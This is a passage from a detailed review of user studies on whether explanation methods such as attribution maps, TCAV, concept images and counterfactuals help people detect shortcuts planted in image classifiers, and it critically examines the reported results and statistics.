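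The colour result matters most for finding shortcuts, and there counterfactuals were ahead by 23 points. Part of that gain could come from participants being readier to call any colour change relevant, since false alarms about the background rose by 17 points. False alarms about posture were almost the same with both displays, so participants were not readier to call everything relevant. False alarms are also less harmful than misses here, because people who suspect the background can change it and run the model again, but they won't test for a shortcut they haven't noticed.

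The grid's 93% for shape is less impressive than it looks, because a grid can show that a feature correlates with the model's output but not that the model uses it. The grid sorts images by the model's score, which mostly follows the legs, and in this dataset shape correlates with the legs. If the grid images had the same biases as the training images, cubes would have gathered on one side and balls on the other even if the model had ignored shape.

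The study could not reveal this weakness, because neither of its irrelevant attributes was related to the species. A fairer test would include a feature that predicts the label but that the model ignores, like the cab captions in the caption experiment. In a grid of captioned images sorted by the network's score, the captions would have lined up with "cab", and people would very likely have wrongly concluded that the network relied on them.

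### What a score below chance means

With three relevant attributes and two irrelevant ones, someone who answers "relevant" with probability *p*, regardless of the attribute, has an expected score of

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

Someone who always answers "irrelevant" would get 40%, and someone who always answers "relevant" would get 60%. The concept group's 32% is lower than both, so neither guessing nor favoring one answer can explain it.

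The table shows that, on average, 37% of the group called a relevant attribute relevant, while 75% called an irrelevant one relevant. Their answers depended on the attributes, but in the wrong direction, so reversing every answer would have made 68% of them correct.

It is hard to see how the display could have led twice as many people to choose posture as colour. Sixt and colleagues expected the concepts to fail because highlighting cannot separate features that occupy the same place, and one participant wrote that the highlighting "could be because of color, shape or rotation". But this confusion should make the answers about all three more similar.

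The background result is also odd, and coarse highlighting may be part of the reason. Each position on an 8-by-8 map covers a large patch of the picture, so highlights would often have spilled over the animal's edges. One participant complained that every highlight covered at least the entire animal. But the participant who listed colour, shape and rotation had noticed that some rows highlighted the animal and left out the background, which is a good reason to call the background irrelevant.

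A scoring error that reversed this one group's answers would produce the same pattern. Without the error, the group would have scored 68%, and 81% would have correctly rejected the background. There is no direct evidence of such an error, and people do sometimes misread a display systematically, but the raw answers would be worth checking before concluding that concepts mislead people. Correcting the error would not change the ranking, since 68% is still well below the grid's 81%.

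### How participants reasoned

The written answers are more useful for understanding common mistakes. In all three groups, people expected every image to fit a rule. One participant in the grid group reasoned that colour could not matter because both species came in blue. Most people who argued this way missed the colour shortcut. Others accepted that Peekies were more likely, but not certain, to be blue, which helped them deal with the exceptions.

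This probably explains why counterfactuals helped with colour. In the grid, the shortcut appears as a tendency across 50 different animals, with many exceptions. In a counterfactual row, a single animal changes colour as the score changes, and the change goes in the same direction in row after row, so a person looking for a strict rule will find one.

People using the grid paid most attention to the "very certain" and "unsure" columns. This was sensible, but the model's inconsistencies can look like evidence of a hidden rule. For example, 14 participants were puzzled by animals with obvious leg positions that the model had rated "unsure".

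Participants in the concept group struggled to interpret the highlighting. Across the study, 38 people expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One participant who complained about the highlighting would have accepted leg position as relevant only if the display had highlighted both the legs and the adjoining spine. Leg position is a relation between two parts of the body, so it may have no region of its own to highlight. Participants also commonly counted how often a feature seemed to matter, especially when they were shown concepts.

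In the counterfactual group, faint changes in the background led to nearly all of the 13 false alarms. Of the participants who mentioned the background in their answers, 29 saw no change and 21 saw one. Twelve of those 21 wrongly concluded that the background was relevant, and the other nine thought the change was too slight to matter.

Participants who saw the background change were right, though the change was small. The researchers trained a second network to measure each attribute in an image, scoring the ones discussed here from 0 to 1. Along a counterfactual row, leg position changed by 0.66 on average, shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and background by 0.045. Schüßler points out that every pixel has some marginal influence on the model, so moving along the classifier's weights alters everything slightly. The background also fills much of the picture, so even a slight change is easy to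 notice.

A second problem is that the most visible change along a row is not necessarily the one that most affects the model's score. In these measurements, shape changed more than colour, but colour had the larger effect on the score. This problem didn't show up in the study because participants only had to choose between "relevant" and "irrelevant". An engineer using the rows to decide which shortcut to fix first could easily choose the wrong one.

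Delzer and Bender write that each counterfactual image should ideally change a single concept, and that a set of them should together reveal everything the model relies on. The Two4Two rows fell short of this because they changed legs, colour and shape all at once. Separate rows for each would have made the comparison easier, and a row in which only the background changed would have shown how little it affected the score. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) finds that current methods still have major shortcomings and stresses that a counterfactual must show when a model really does rely on the background.

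### Would other concepts have done better?

The obvious objection is that the study tested only one concept method, at one layer, in one display. Sixt and colleagues partly accept this, saying a limited budget kept the number of conditions small and leaving finding the best display for each method to future work. They also argue that a method that does badly on Two4Two would probably do badly on photographs in which features overlap.

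Sixt's team departed from Zhang and colleagues' method in two ways that support the objection. First, Zhang and colleagues used a non-negative factorisation, in which components can add to each other but not cancel out. In their own experiments with people, these concepts were easier to interpret than those from two alternatives. Sixt's team had to use ordinary factorisation because Two4Two's network has negative activations. Second, Zhang and colleagues took their concepts from the last suitable layer, arguing that later layers hold more meaningful features and have a simpler link to the output. Sixt's team used layer 342 of 641 as a compromise between meaning and spatial detail. Either change could have made the components harder to understand and weakened their connection to the score.

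A better layer would not solve the problem of overlap, however, because any display that highlights regions will have trouble separating a block's colour from its shape. The researchers' reply is convincing on this point, and it applies to photographs too. A network that judges people by skin colour could produce much the same highlights as one that judges them by facial shape.

The reply doesn't apply to all concept explanations. TCAV scores a concept that the user has named, so it doesn't need to highlight anything. A user could collect pictures of blue animals with varied shapes and postures and get a score for "blue", but they would already have to suspect colour.

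The missing scores matter at least as much as the choice of layer. People in the concept group had to judge what a model relied on without an arrangement that showed how its output varied. The study therefore tested concepts as a replacement for the example grid, but an engineer could use both. A fourth group given both could have tested whether concepts add anything to a grid, which is still an open question.

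Later work on concept discovery suggests that these weaknesses are not limited to this study. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) finds that concept discovery methods have reported high faithfulness to the model using inadequate measures, while the explanations users see do not clearly lead to the model's output. Two4Two's weakly correlated components are an example of this gap between explanation and output. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, raises a related problem with a newer method, which captures more of what a model uses but can be hard for people to understand.

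### Later comparisons with example images

Schüßler writes that a later experiment "partially replicated" the result. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran that experiment with 125 people recruited on Mechanical Turk and reported it in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. Their model recognised scenes such as bedrooms, and their concepts were objects that people had labelled in advance, such as "bed" or "lamp". Participants had to work out which of four classes the model had chosen for an image.

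In the concept groups, participants ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see in the picture. The interface then added up the weights of those concepts for each class, and the class with the highest total counted as the participant's prediction. A fourth group instead saw ten example images for each class.

| Display | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
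| 16 concepts | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Participants would have scored 25% by guessing, so all four displays helped. Individual scores had standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, and each group had only about 30 people if the groups were equal in size, so a 5-point gap could easily be chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concept explanations offered little or no advantage and took longer.

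The concept groups also had considerable help. The researchers used only images for which the correct concepts led to the model's actual prediction, and the interface did the arithmetic, so a participant who ticked every box correctly would have scored 100%. Participants scored lower because they missed concepts that were present. They recognised 72% of these when there were 8 concepts to check and 57% when there were 32.

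"Partially replicated" is therefore generous. Neither experiment found concept explanations clearly better than example images, but they did much worse in one and about equally well in the other. The second experiment also had no planted shortcut. It tested whether participants could predict the model's output, which is a different skill from finding out why the model gives that output. For example, a participant can match a new picture to ten example bedrooms without knowing what the model relies on.

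Explaining a model with labelled concepts requires a set of labelled pictures, and in the same paper Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same model with two different sets. The top concepts for "corn field" were field, plant, sky and streetlight with the first set, but included tire and dog with the second. Anyone looking for shortcuts would suspect "dog", but dogs appeared in 12% of the second set and only 0.5% of the first, so the choice of pictures may have created the apparent link. TCAV's results also depended on the set. The directions it found for the same concept in the two sets were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

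Example images have also done well against synthetic images designed to show what excites one part of a network. Schüßler reviews two small experiments by Borowski and colleagues, with 10 and 23 participants, that compared the two. Photographs that strongly excited the same part helped people predict its response to new images better than the synthetic images did. Schüßler concludes that example images are a serious alternative to other explanations and not just a baseline. They are also easier to use, since they work with any model, while the counterfactuals in Two4Two require a network that can run backwards.

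More recent studies have tested concepts as an aid to decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) note that concept explanations had underperformed in earlier work on finding biases and predicting model outputs. They tested models that use named concepts to make predictions, with 12 dermatology clinicians diagnosing skin conditions and 104 people playing blackjack. Participants agreed with the model more often when they could see its concepts, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The study had no group that saw example images, so it provides little evidence on whether concepts work better than a grid, but it shows that people can trust a model more without making better decisions.

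The Two4Two study would be fairly cheap to repeat. Sixt and colleagues released their dataset, videos and study design, and they estimate that repeating both experiments would cost about £2,500. Testing one new display against the grid would cost about £1,400.

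## Do explanations expose a shortcut that the user has not been warned about?

In the main experiment on this question (Adebayo et al., 2022), explanations made unwarned participants more doubtful about a model with a planted shortcut, but not doubtful enough to reject it. The only group that rejected the model had been warned about possible shortcuts and shown a TCAV chart.

Unwarned users are the most important group to test, because someone who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag has little need for an explanation. They can paste the tag onto some X-rays and see whether the predictions change, which is how the researchers confirmed the flaw. Explanations may still help with suspected shortcuts that are harder to add or remove, such as a chest drain.

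The study tried to resolve a conflict in earlier work. Some researchers had published cases in which an explanation revealed a shortcut, such as a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But in other researchers' tests, users who were given explanations struggled to find such flaws. Adebayo and colleagues point out that in the successful cases, people often knew or suspected the shortcut before they saw the explanation.

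### Three shortcuts and three tasks

The team planted three features: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They call the first two visible and the blur non-visible.

They used each feature in three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of bone age, from infancy to post-puberty (12,282 training images); grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4 (5,778 training images); and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, the planted feature appeared only in images of one class, such as pre-puberty hands or grade 2 knees. For each condition, they trained five copies of the network from different random starting points.

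The study compared only shortcut models with a spurious score above 0.85 and normal models with a score below 0.1. If a tag swayed a model's predictions half the time, the model would belong to neither group, and many real shortcuts may have this kind of partial effect.

"Normal" here also means only free of the three planted shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets could contain others.

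### Comparing attribution maps by computer

The team measured the similarity of attribution maps with SSIM, an index on which 1 means identical images. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. Each of their three measures, and a variant of the third, compares a different pair of maps.

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
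|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | The shortcut model's map of an image with the feature, and an ideal map that marks only the feature | The map points to the shortcut |
| Unknown shortcut ("cause for concern") | The two models' maps of an image without the feature | Nothing in the map would alert a user |
| False alarm | The two models' maps of an image with the feature | The normal model looks as if it had the flaw |
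| False alarm, variant | The normal model's map of an image with the feature, and the ideal map | The map points to a feature that the model ignores |

The participants later saw SmoothGrad maps, which gave these values:

| Measure | Tag: hands | Tag: knees | Tag: dogs | Blur: hands | Blur: knees | Blur: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
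| Unknown shortcut | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| False alarm, variant | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 | – | – | – |

The first row shows that SmoothGrad marked the tag fairly well when the tag was in the picture. Guided Backpropagation, a method that passes only positive signals back through the network, did better, scoring 0.81 for hands and 0.88 for dogs. None of the four methods tested scored above 0.35 for the blur. However, an appendix table gives much higher values, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what looks like the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays. The paper does not explain the difference, so the blur result is less certain than the tag result.

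A map that highlights the tag helps a user detect the shortcut only if a normal model's map does not highlight it too. On the dog task, SmoothGrad maps matched the ideal tag map almost as well for the normal model (0.73) as for the shortcut model (0.76). Plain gradient maps matched it slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted on a dog picture would therefore have had almost no reason to conclude that the model used it. The difference was clearer on hand X-rays, where the normal model scored 0.53 and the shortcut model 0.66.

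*Feature salience* confirms the false alarms in a more controlled test, which used 4,800 pictures of cats, 4,800 of dogs, and three groups of networks. The first group trained with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second with it on half of each, and the third without it. The first group's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer predicted the animal, which shows that these networks had learned the shortcut.

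All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups of networks. The watermark's presence in the picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, but whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. In 2019, one of these methods, with the same settings, was celebrated for revealing that a horse classifier relied on a photographer's watermark. That finding may well have been correct, but the map would probably have looked much the same if the classifier had ignored the watermark.

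### Ordinary images and unknown shortcuts

The second measure simulates a user who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps of such images give no sign of the tag or the stripes, but their numbers only partly support this. Guided Backpropagation did produce fairly similar maps for the two models, with similarity scores of 0.64 to 0.75 for the tag. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the two models' maps of ordinary images looked rather different.

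The values for the blur are mostly lower still. If a low value meant that users would become suspicious, the blur would have been the easiest shortcut to catch, which is implausible. Networks trained from different random starting points may produce quite different maps even when neither has a flaw. The team could have checked this by comparing two normal models, since it had five copies of each model, but that comparison is missing.

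The conclusion probably still holds in practice, because a user normally has one model and nothing to compare it with. They can only look for maps that seem wrong on their own, such as one that highlights the area outside the chest in a chest X-ray.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested an automatic version of this check. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from the NIH and ran them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding that a network reported, they calculated how strongly the saliency map concentrated on the chest. They then used AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, to measure how well this number separated correct findings from false ones.

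For one of the two networks, the map score reached 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi, while the network's own confidence reached 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. For both networks, the data ruled out an AUC gain of more than 0.011 from adding the map score to an error detector based on confidence. The test covered all errors, not only those due to shortcuts, and involved no human readers, but it suggests that a plausible-looking map is weak evidence that a prediction is right.

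### TCAV scores and influential training images

The TCAV test on hand X-rays used concepts that a radiologist would check when estimating bone age: three sets of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. A radiologist marked these regions, and the team collected 325 images per concept. They also made concepts for the planted features. They compared two sets of scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether both could plausibly come from the same distribution.

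TCAV revealed that the model relied on the tag or the stripes when it was given a concept for them, but it did not reveal reliance on the blur even with a concept for it. When the team left out the planted concepts and compared only the scores for parts of the hand, they found no significant difference between the shortcut model and the normal one. A model could depend almost entirely on the tag, and the bars for the wrist and finger joints would still look ordinary. The non-significant result does not prove that the scores were the same, but any difference was evidently not obvious.

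TCAV had the clear advantage of being less prone to false alarms than attribution maps. Its scores for the normal models did not suggest that these models relied on the planted features.

For influential training images, the team measured quality as earlier work had, by the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. A higher share is supposed to indicate a better explanation, but the share rose when the model relied on a shortcut. This makes sense, because a tagged pre-puberty hand brings up other tagged hands, and every tagged hand in the training data is pre-puberty. The ranking therefore looks more coherent for the worse model, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that this could give users "illusory confidence".

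### Warned and unwarned participants

The human study had 200 participants. The researchers explicitly warned a random subset about potential shortcuts and called the rest "blinded". Participants judged a dog-breed classifier using SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images. A control condition showed only the model's predictions. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

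The table shows the median ratings. An asterisk marks a result that the authors report as statistically significant.

| Display | Normal model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, unwarned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

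Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to conclusively reject the shortcut model, and that among warned participants, only those given TCAV explanations rejected it. They count a median of 2 as rejection, but not a median of 3, which is the middle of the scale.

That description is fair, but the abstract's word "ineffective" is too strong. Without a warning, the median rating for the shortcut model was 4 with predictions only and 3 with each of the three explanations, and the authors mark all three results as significant. SmoothGrad and TCAV did not simply lower ratings for every model, since the normal model's median without a warning stayed at 4 with both. Influential training images may have lowered ratings regardless of the model, since both models had a median of 3.

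The warning also lowered some ratings of the normal model. Three of the four warned groups, including the one shown only predictions, gave it a median rating of just 3. Distrusting a sound model is a false alarm, although some participants may have spotted a real flaw that the researchers had not planted.

Unwarned participants with TCAV gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the shortcut model 3, while warned participants gave them 3 and 2. The difference was one point in both groups. Judging by the medians, the warning made participants stricter, which moved the shortcut model from "unsure" to "rejected", but it didn't make them better at telling the models apart.

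The control group gives reason for caution about this reading. After a warning, people who saw only predictions wrongly rated the shortcut model higher than the normal one, at 4 against 3. Relative to this group, TCAV users did better with a warning than without one. But there is no obvious reason for a warning to make people prefer the flawed model, so the control group's preference may be due to chance.

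Chance could easily have affected these results. There were eight combinations of display and warning, so if each participant belonged to only one, each group had about 25 people. The Hospitalist reports that the clinician trial of biased diagnostic models had more than 220 people in each group. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was 3 for the shortcut model and 4 for the control, both with and without a warning, yet the authors mark only the unwarned result as significant, so the underlying ratings must have differed in ways the medians don't show.

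### Who the participants were and what they found

The paper describes its participants as practitioners in several places, but most of them were not.

| Machine-learning background | Participants |
|---|---|
| Researcher | 30 |
| Practitioner | 21 |
| Major familiarity | 50 |
| Limited familiarity | 47 |
| No familiarity | 52 |

Only 51 of the 200 participants worked with machine learning as researchers or practitioners, which would be about six people in a group of 25. The paper does not report their ratings separately, so it is unclear whether professionals would also have missed the shortcut. The human study also covered only dogs, while the paper's motivating example is an engineer who receives a knee X-ray model that depends on a hospital tag.

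A larger problem is that participants may have given a rating of 3 either because they missed the shortcut or because they saw it and didn't mind. Their written reasons could have distinguished the two cases, but the paper reports only the ratings.

The TCAV result is especially hard to interpret for this reason. For the dog task, the team's ordinary concepts were floppy ears, erect ears, head type and colour. The paper does not report whether the charts shown to unwarned participants also had a bar for the planted feature. If the bar was there, participants saw the shortcut listed by name with a high score and still did not reject the model, which would be a failure of judgement rather than detection. If it was missing, the charts contained no sign of the shortcut, and the drop from 4 to 3 must have had another cause.

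### Why each method misses a shortcut that nobody suspects

TCAV tests only the concepts that a user thinks of. The results appear in a single bar chart, but the method tests each concept separately, so leaving one out doesn't change the other bars. The chart also doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour the listed concepts account for.

An attribution map can mark a shortcut only if the image contains it. Adebayo and colleagues add that the user must also compute the map for the class linked to the shortcut. How easily someone meets such an image by accident depends on how common it is. If a share *q* of the images contain the shortcut and the user looks at *n* maps of randomly chosen images, the chance of missing every one is

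$$(1-q)^n$$

In a hypothetical dataset where 1% of X-rays have a tag, a user who checks 20 maps has an 82% chance of never seeing one. If 20% have a tag, the chance falls to about 1%. In planted datasets, where a whole class has the tag, users will soon come across it. Recognising it as a problem is harder, because a map may highlight the tag whether or not the model uses it.

Some shortcuts also lie in the same place as the real evidence. *Mask of truth* (2024), which masked parts of medical images to see how networks responded, warns that a network analyzing photographs of the back of the eye may focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature in it. A user who checks only where the network focuses would not notice the shortcut.

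Adebayo and colleagues argue that influential training images expose a shortcut only if the user chooses a test image that contains it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* suggests that this condition is too strict. The paper starts from a test image of a sheep without a red patch, which the network had called a cow, and ranks the training images by how similarly to the test image they would change the network. The most influential images were sheep with the patch, and a heat map over the training image, rather than the test image, marked the patch.

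The user therefore doesn't need to suspect the patch, but does need a labelled image that lacks it and that the model misclassifies. The task was also made easier because the researchers had added the patch to the training images of the sheep class, so browsing those images would have revealed it. The same may be true of the 2022 study, where every pre-puberty hand in the training data had a tag. If an untagged hand brought up pre-puberty X-rays, the user would have seen a tag on each one and would only have had to wonder why.

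Automatic concept discovery methods don't require the user to name concepts. Adebayo and colleagues tested one such method, ACE, which cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and scores each group with TCAV. They found that the cutting step isolated the planted tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for the planted stripes or blur.

The authors take the 25% as a sign that ACE might miss hidden shortcuts. This is not convincing for the tag, because ACE pools segments from many images, and clean segments of the tag from a quarter of them could be plenty to form a group. Testing the whole method would have shown whether they are. The failures with stripes and blur are more serious, because a feature that never forms a segment cannot become a concept.

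Newer methods need no such segments. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) takes crops from images that a model assigns to a class, extracts concepts from the model's activations, and ranks those concepts by their role in the model's mistakes. Suppose the model relies on a planted patch to recognize sheep. If it rejects a sheep because the patch is missing, correcting the mistake means increasing the activations that represent the patch. If it accepts a cow because the patch is present, correcting the mistake means reducing them. A concept that shows both patterns is a likely shortcut.

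The ranking requires ordinary class labels but no list of suspected shortcuts. It depends on the model's mistakes, so it will work poorly if every available image still has the shortcut in its usual place. Someone also has to look at the top-ranked concept and recognise what it shows.

### The reply: a trained classifier in place of the user

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) responded to Adebayo's group. They agreed that people may struggle to find an unknown shortcut, but wanted to know whether the explanations contain the information needed to find it. To test this without human subjects, they trained a second classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a model with a shortcut.

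Cardozo and colleagues first criticised the three measures from the 2022 study. One measures similarity between heat maps, another between concept scores and the third between lists of training images. These are different quantities, so comparing them cannot show which type of explanation is best. The measures can also give useless explanations high scores. Cardozo and colleagues made perfect heat maps for an imaginary shortcut and compared them with noise. On the measure for known shortcuts, the perfect maps scored 1.000 and noise 0.965. On their own test, the perfect maps scored 82% and noise 51%, about what guessing would give.

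For each shortcut, the team trained 100 models with it and 100 without it, all from different starting points. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, labeled by whether the model had the shortcut. They then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models, for images it had not seen. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

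The name comes from information theory. If *E*₁ and *E*₀ are the distributions of explanations from models with and without the shortcut, the loss of an ideal classifier, in bits, is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(E_1, E_0)$$

where *D*ⱼₛ, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical, in which case the classifier can only flip a coin, and 1 if they never overlap. The team's classifiers were usually not accurate enough for this formula to hold, so they reported accuracy instead.

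The researchers planted a small square, a vertical stripe or random noise in computer-generated pictures of flat shapes (dSprites) and three-dimensional scenes (3dshapes). The explanations were Integrated Gradients maps, influential training images and concepts extracted from the network. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the three shortcuts. "Unrelated images" belong to classes without the shortcut and do not contain it.

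| Explanation | Flat shapes: all images | Flat shapes: unrelated images | 3D scenes: all images | 3D scenes: unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

Most surprisingly, the classifier could almost always detect whether the model had learned a shortcut for some other class, even when given a heat map of an unrelated three-dimensional scene with no shortcut in it. Cardozo and colleagues write that these maps contained no obvious sign that a person could use. The classifier's success fits the low similarity values in the 2022 study, which also suggested that models with and without a shortcut produce different maps of ordinary images.

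The classifier result does not show that explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. The classifier was trained on labeled explanations from 70 flawed and 70 clean models, and the flawed ones all had the same kind of shortcut as those in the test. That is far more help than the warned participants had. A stronger experiment would train the classifier on models with a square as the shortcut and test it on models with a stripe. An engineer with one suspicious model also has no set of 200 comparable models to learn from.

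It is also unclear what the classifier detected. Training with a shortcut may change a network in general ways, for example by making it respond less strongly to shapes, and the classifier could have picked up on that. It would then detect a difference without identifying the feature an engineer has to remove to repair the model.

The ranking of the methods is nearly the reverse of the one in the human study. Concepts gave the classifier the least useful information, partly because they reduce a model to a few numbers. In the human study, people rejected the flawed model only when they were shown TCAV, which also reduces a model to a few numbers. The two studies used different concept methods, but a plausible reason is that people can read a labelled bar but not a faint statistical pattern in a heat map.

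### Later studies with human participants

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a planted image shortcut to repeat the comparison between warned and unwarned people. Several recent studies are partly similar.

*DEXTER* (2025) describes a system that writes text reports about an image classifier. In its user study, 100 Mechanical Turk workers read reports on a classifier trained with and without a planted gender bias, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each report reflected the presence or absence of bias. The workers knew from the question what to look for, so the result applies to warned users. They also judged the reports rather than the classifier, and readers have little left to discover when a report says plainly that a model is biased.

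*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* was much larger, with 818 participants, but it did not test planted features in images.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) comes closest to testing unwarned users. The study randomly assigned people on Prolific to explanations with one of three levels of "trust junk", persuasive filler that could make a biased model seem fair and useful. The researchers then read participants' written answers to see who had noticed that the model discriminated by race or gender, or that the explanations were incomplete. According to the title, the filler increased unjustified support for the model. The model's flaw was not an image shortcut, but the written answers help distinguish people who missed the flaw from those who saw it and accepted it, which ratings alone cannot do.

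## Do people treat a shortcut as a fault when concept images show it?

People usually do not treat a shortcut as a fault, judging by an experiment with a simulated AI that rated danger near railway tracks. When all five concept images repeated an irrelevant background, participants rated the AI about as highly as when the backgrounds varied, and sometimes higher. The experiment measured only ratings, so it is unclear how many people noticed the repetition.

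To catch a shortcut this way, a person has to notice that a feature keeps appearing in the explanation and then conclude that the model should not be using it. People can notice the feature without drawing that conclusion. In a 2020 test of dog-breed models, most participants noticed that the attribution maps highlighted an unexpected area, but many still did not reject the model.

A test with census data shows the gap more clearly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had changed the age to 38 for 10% of the high earners to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. The model's predictions therefore spiked at age 38, and the explanation showed the spike in a graph.

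Only 4 of the 11 raised any doubt about it, although the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion. One participant saw that 38 had the largest positive influence, did not know why, and decided that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on the data, got the same result and reported full confidence. That test could not have exposed the problem, because the data itself was at fault.

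Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, and about two-thirds rated the model ready for deployment. Roughly half of the respondents saw explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. This group had less confidence in the model than the others did, but rated it about as ready to deploy.

People may also fail to object because they never find out what the model uses. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, the model predicted academic success from race and gender alone, ignoring grades, and only a minority of participants called it unfair or biased. But the explanations left out crucial information about the model, so this is weak evidence that people knew about the flaw and accepted it.

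### Five pictures with the same background

In *When more precision is worse*, Romy Müller and Wiebke Klausing showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks. A simulated AI had labelled each scene "dangerous" or "not dangerous". Participants first said whether they agreed with the label, then saw five concept images and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

The concept images were other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. The researchers controlled four features: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction the person faced, the person's action and the scene background. For each feature, either all five concept images matched the original photograph or only two or three did. Participants saw each of the 16 combinations eight times, for a total of 128 trials.

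A background that appears in all five images suggests that the AI relies on it. If the AI ignored backgrounds, photographs from other places would activate it just as well, and the concept images would show a mixture. Suppose that a share *q* of the available photographs have the same background as the original. If the AI ignores backgrounds and the five images are independent picks, the chance that all five match is

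$$q^5$$

With *q* = 0.5, this is about 3%, so a match in all five would be hard to explain as a coincidence. With *q* = 0.9, it is 59%, so a match could easily be a coincidence. A user of a real explanation therefore needs to know roughly how common the background is in the dataset.

Train drivers can learn something about danger from a real railway's surroundings, but the experiment's photographs all came from a railway testing facility, and their backgrounds differed only superficially.

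Participants learned from an instruction video that concept images could be too similar to the original, and that this raised doubts about whether the AI was robust enough to recognise other images. Its example was an AI that recognises dogs. Participants knew about this type of fault, but nobody had told them to watch the background. This puts them somewhere between the warned and unwarned participants of the 2022 study.

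### How participants rated the AI

| Feature | Mean rating when the same in all five images | Mean rating when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants clearly preferred the AI to keep the three relevant features the same. They also gave higher ratings when the background stayed the same, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.100). Anyone who regarded the repeated background as a fault should have given a lower rating.

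Because an average close to zero can hide two groups with opposite preferences, Müller and Klausing checked each participant, counting a difference of at least 5 points as a preference. Of the participants, 40 (68%) had no clear preference, 14 (24%) preferred the background to repeat, and 5 (8.5%) preferred it to vary. A 5-point difference is small, so some people probably crossed the threshold by chance. At most a few treated the repetition as a flaw.

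The preference for a repeated background was significant when the person's distance from the tracks was the only relevant feature that varied, and when distance and direction varied but the action stayed the same. When all three relevant features stayed the same, the background made no difference.

Müller and Klausing interpret this by distinguishing two faults. A model may use irrelevant features in addition to relevant ones, which they call overfitting, or instead of them, which is shortcut learning. They conclude that participants seemed indifferent to overfitting and even rewarded shortcut learning.

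The claim that participants rewarded shortcuts is the weaker one. They had no significant preference in the most obvious shortcut case, where only the background repeated and all three relevant features varied. The analysis also tested 31 possible effects, so one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance. The two most complex interactions involving the background barely reached significance (p = 0.046 and p = 0.039). The evidence that participants did not reward varied backgrounds is much clearer, since they did not significantly prefer them in any combination.

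### A preference for precise concepts

An earlier railway experiment suggested that people want concept images to match the original closely. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) had 33 people rate another simulated AI in 60 trials, with five types of concept. The examples below are for a photograph of a person walking on the tracks.

| Type of concept | What the five concept images showed | Mean rating |
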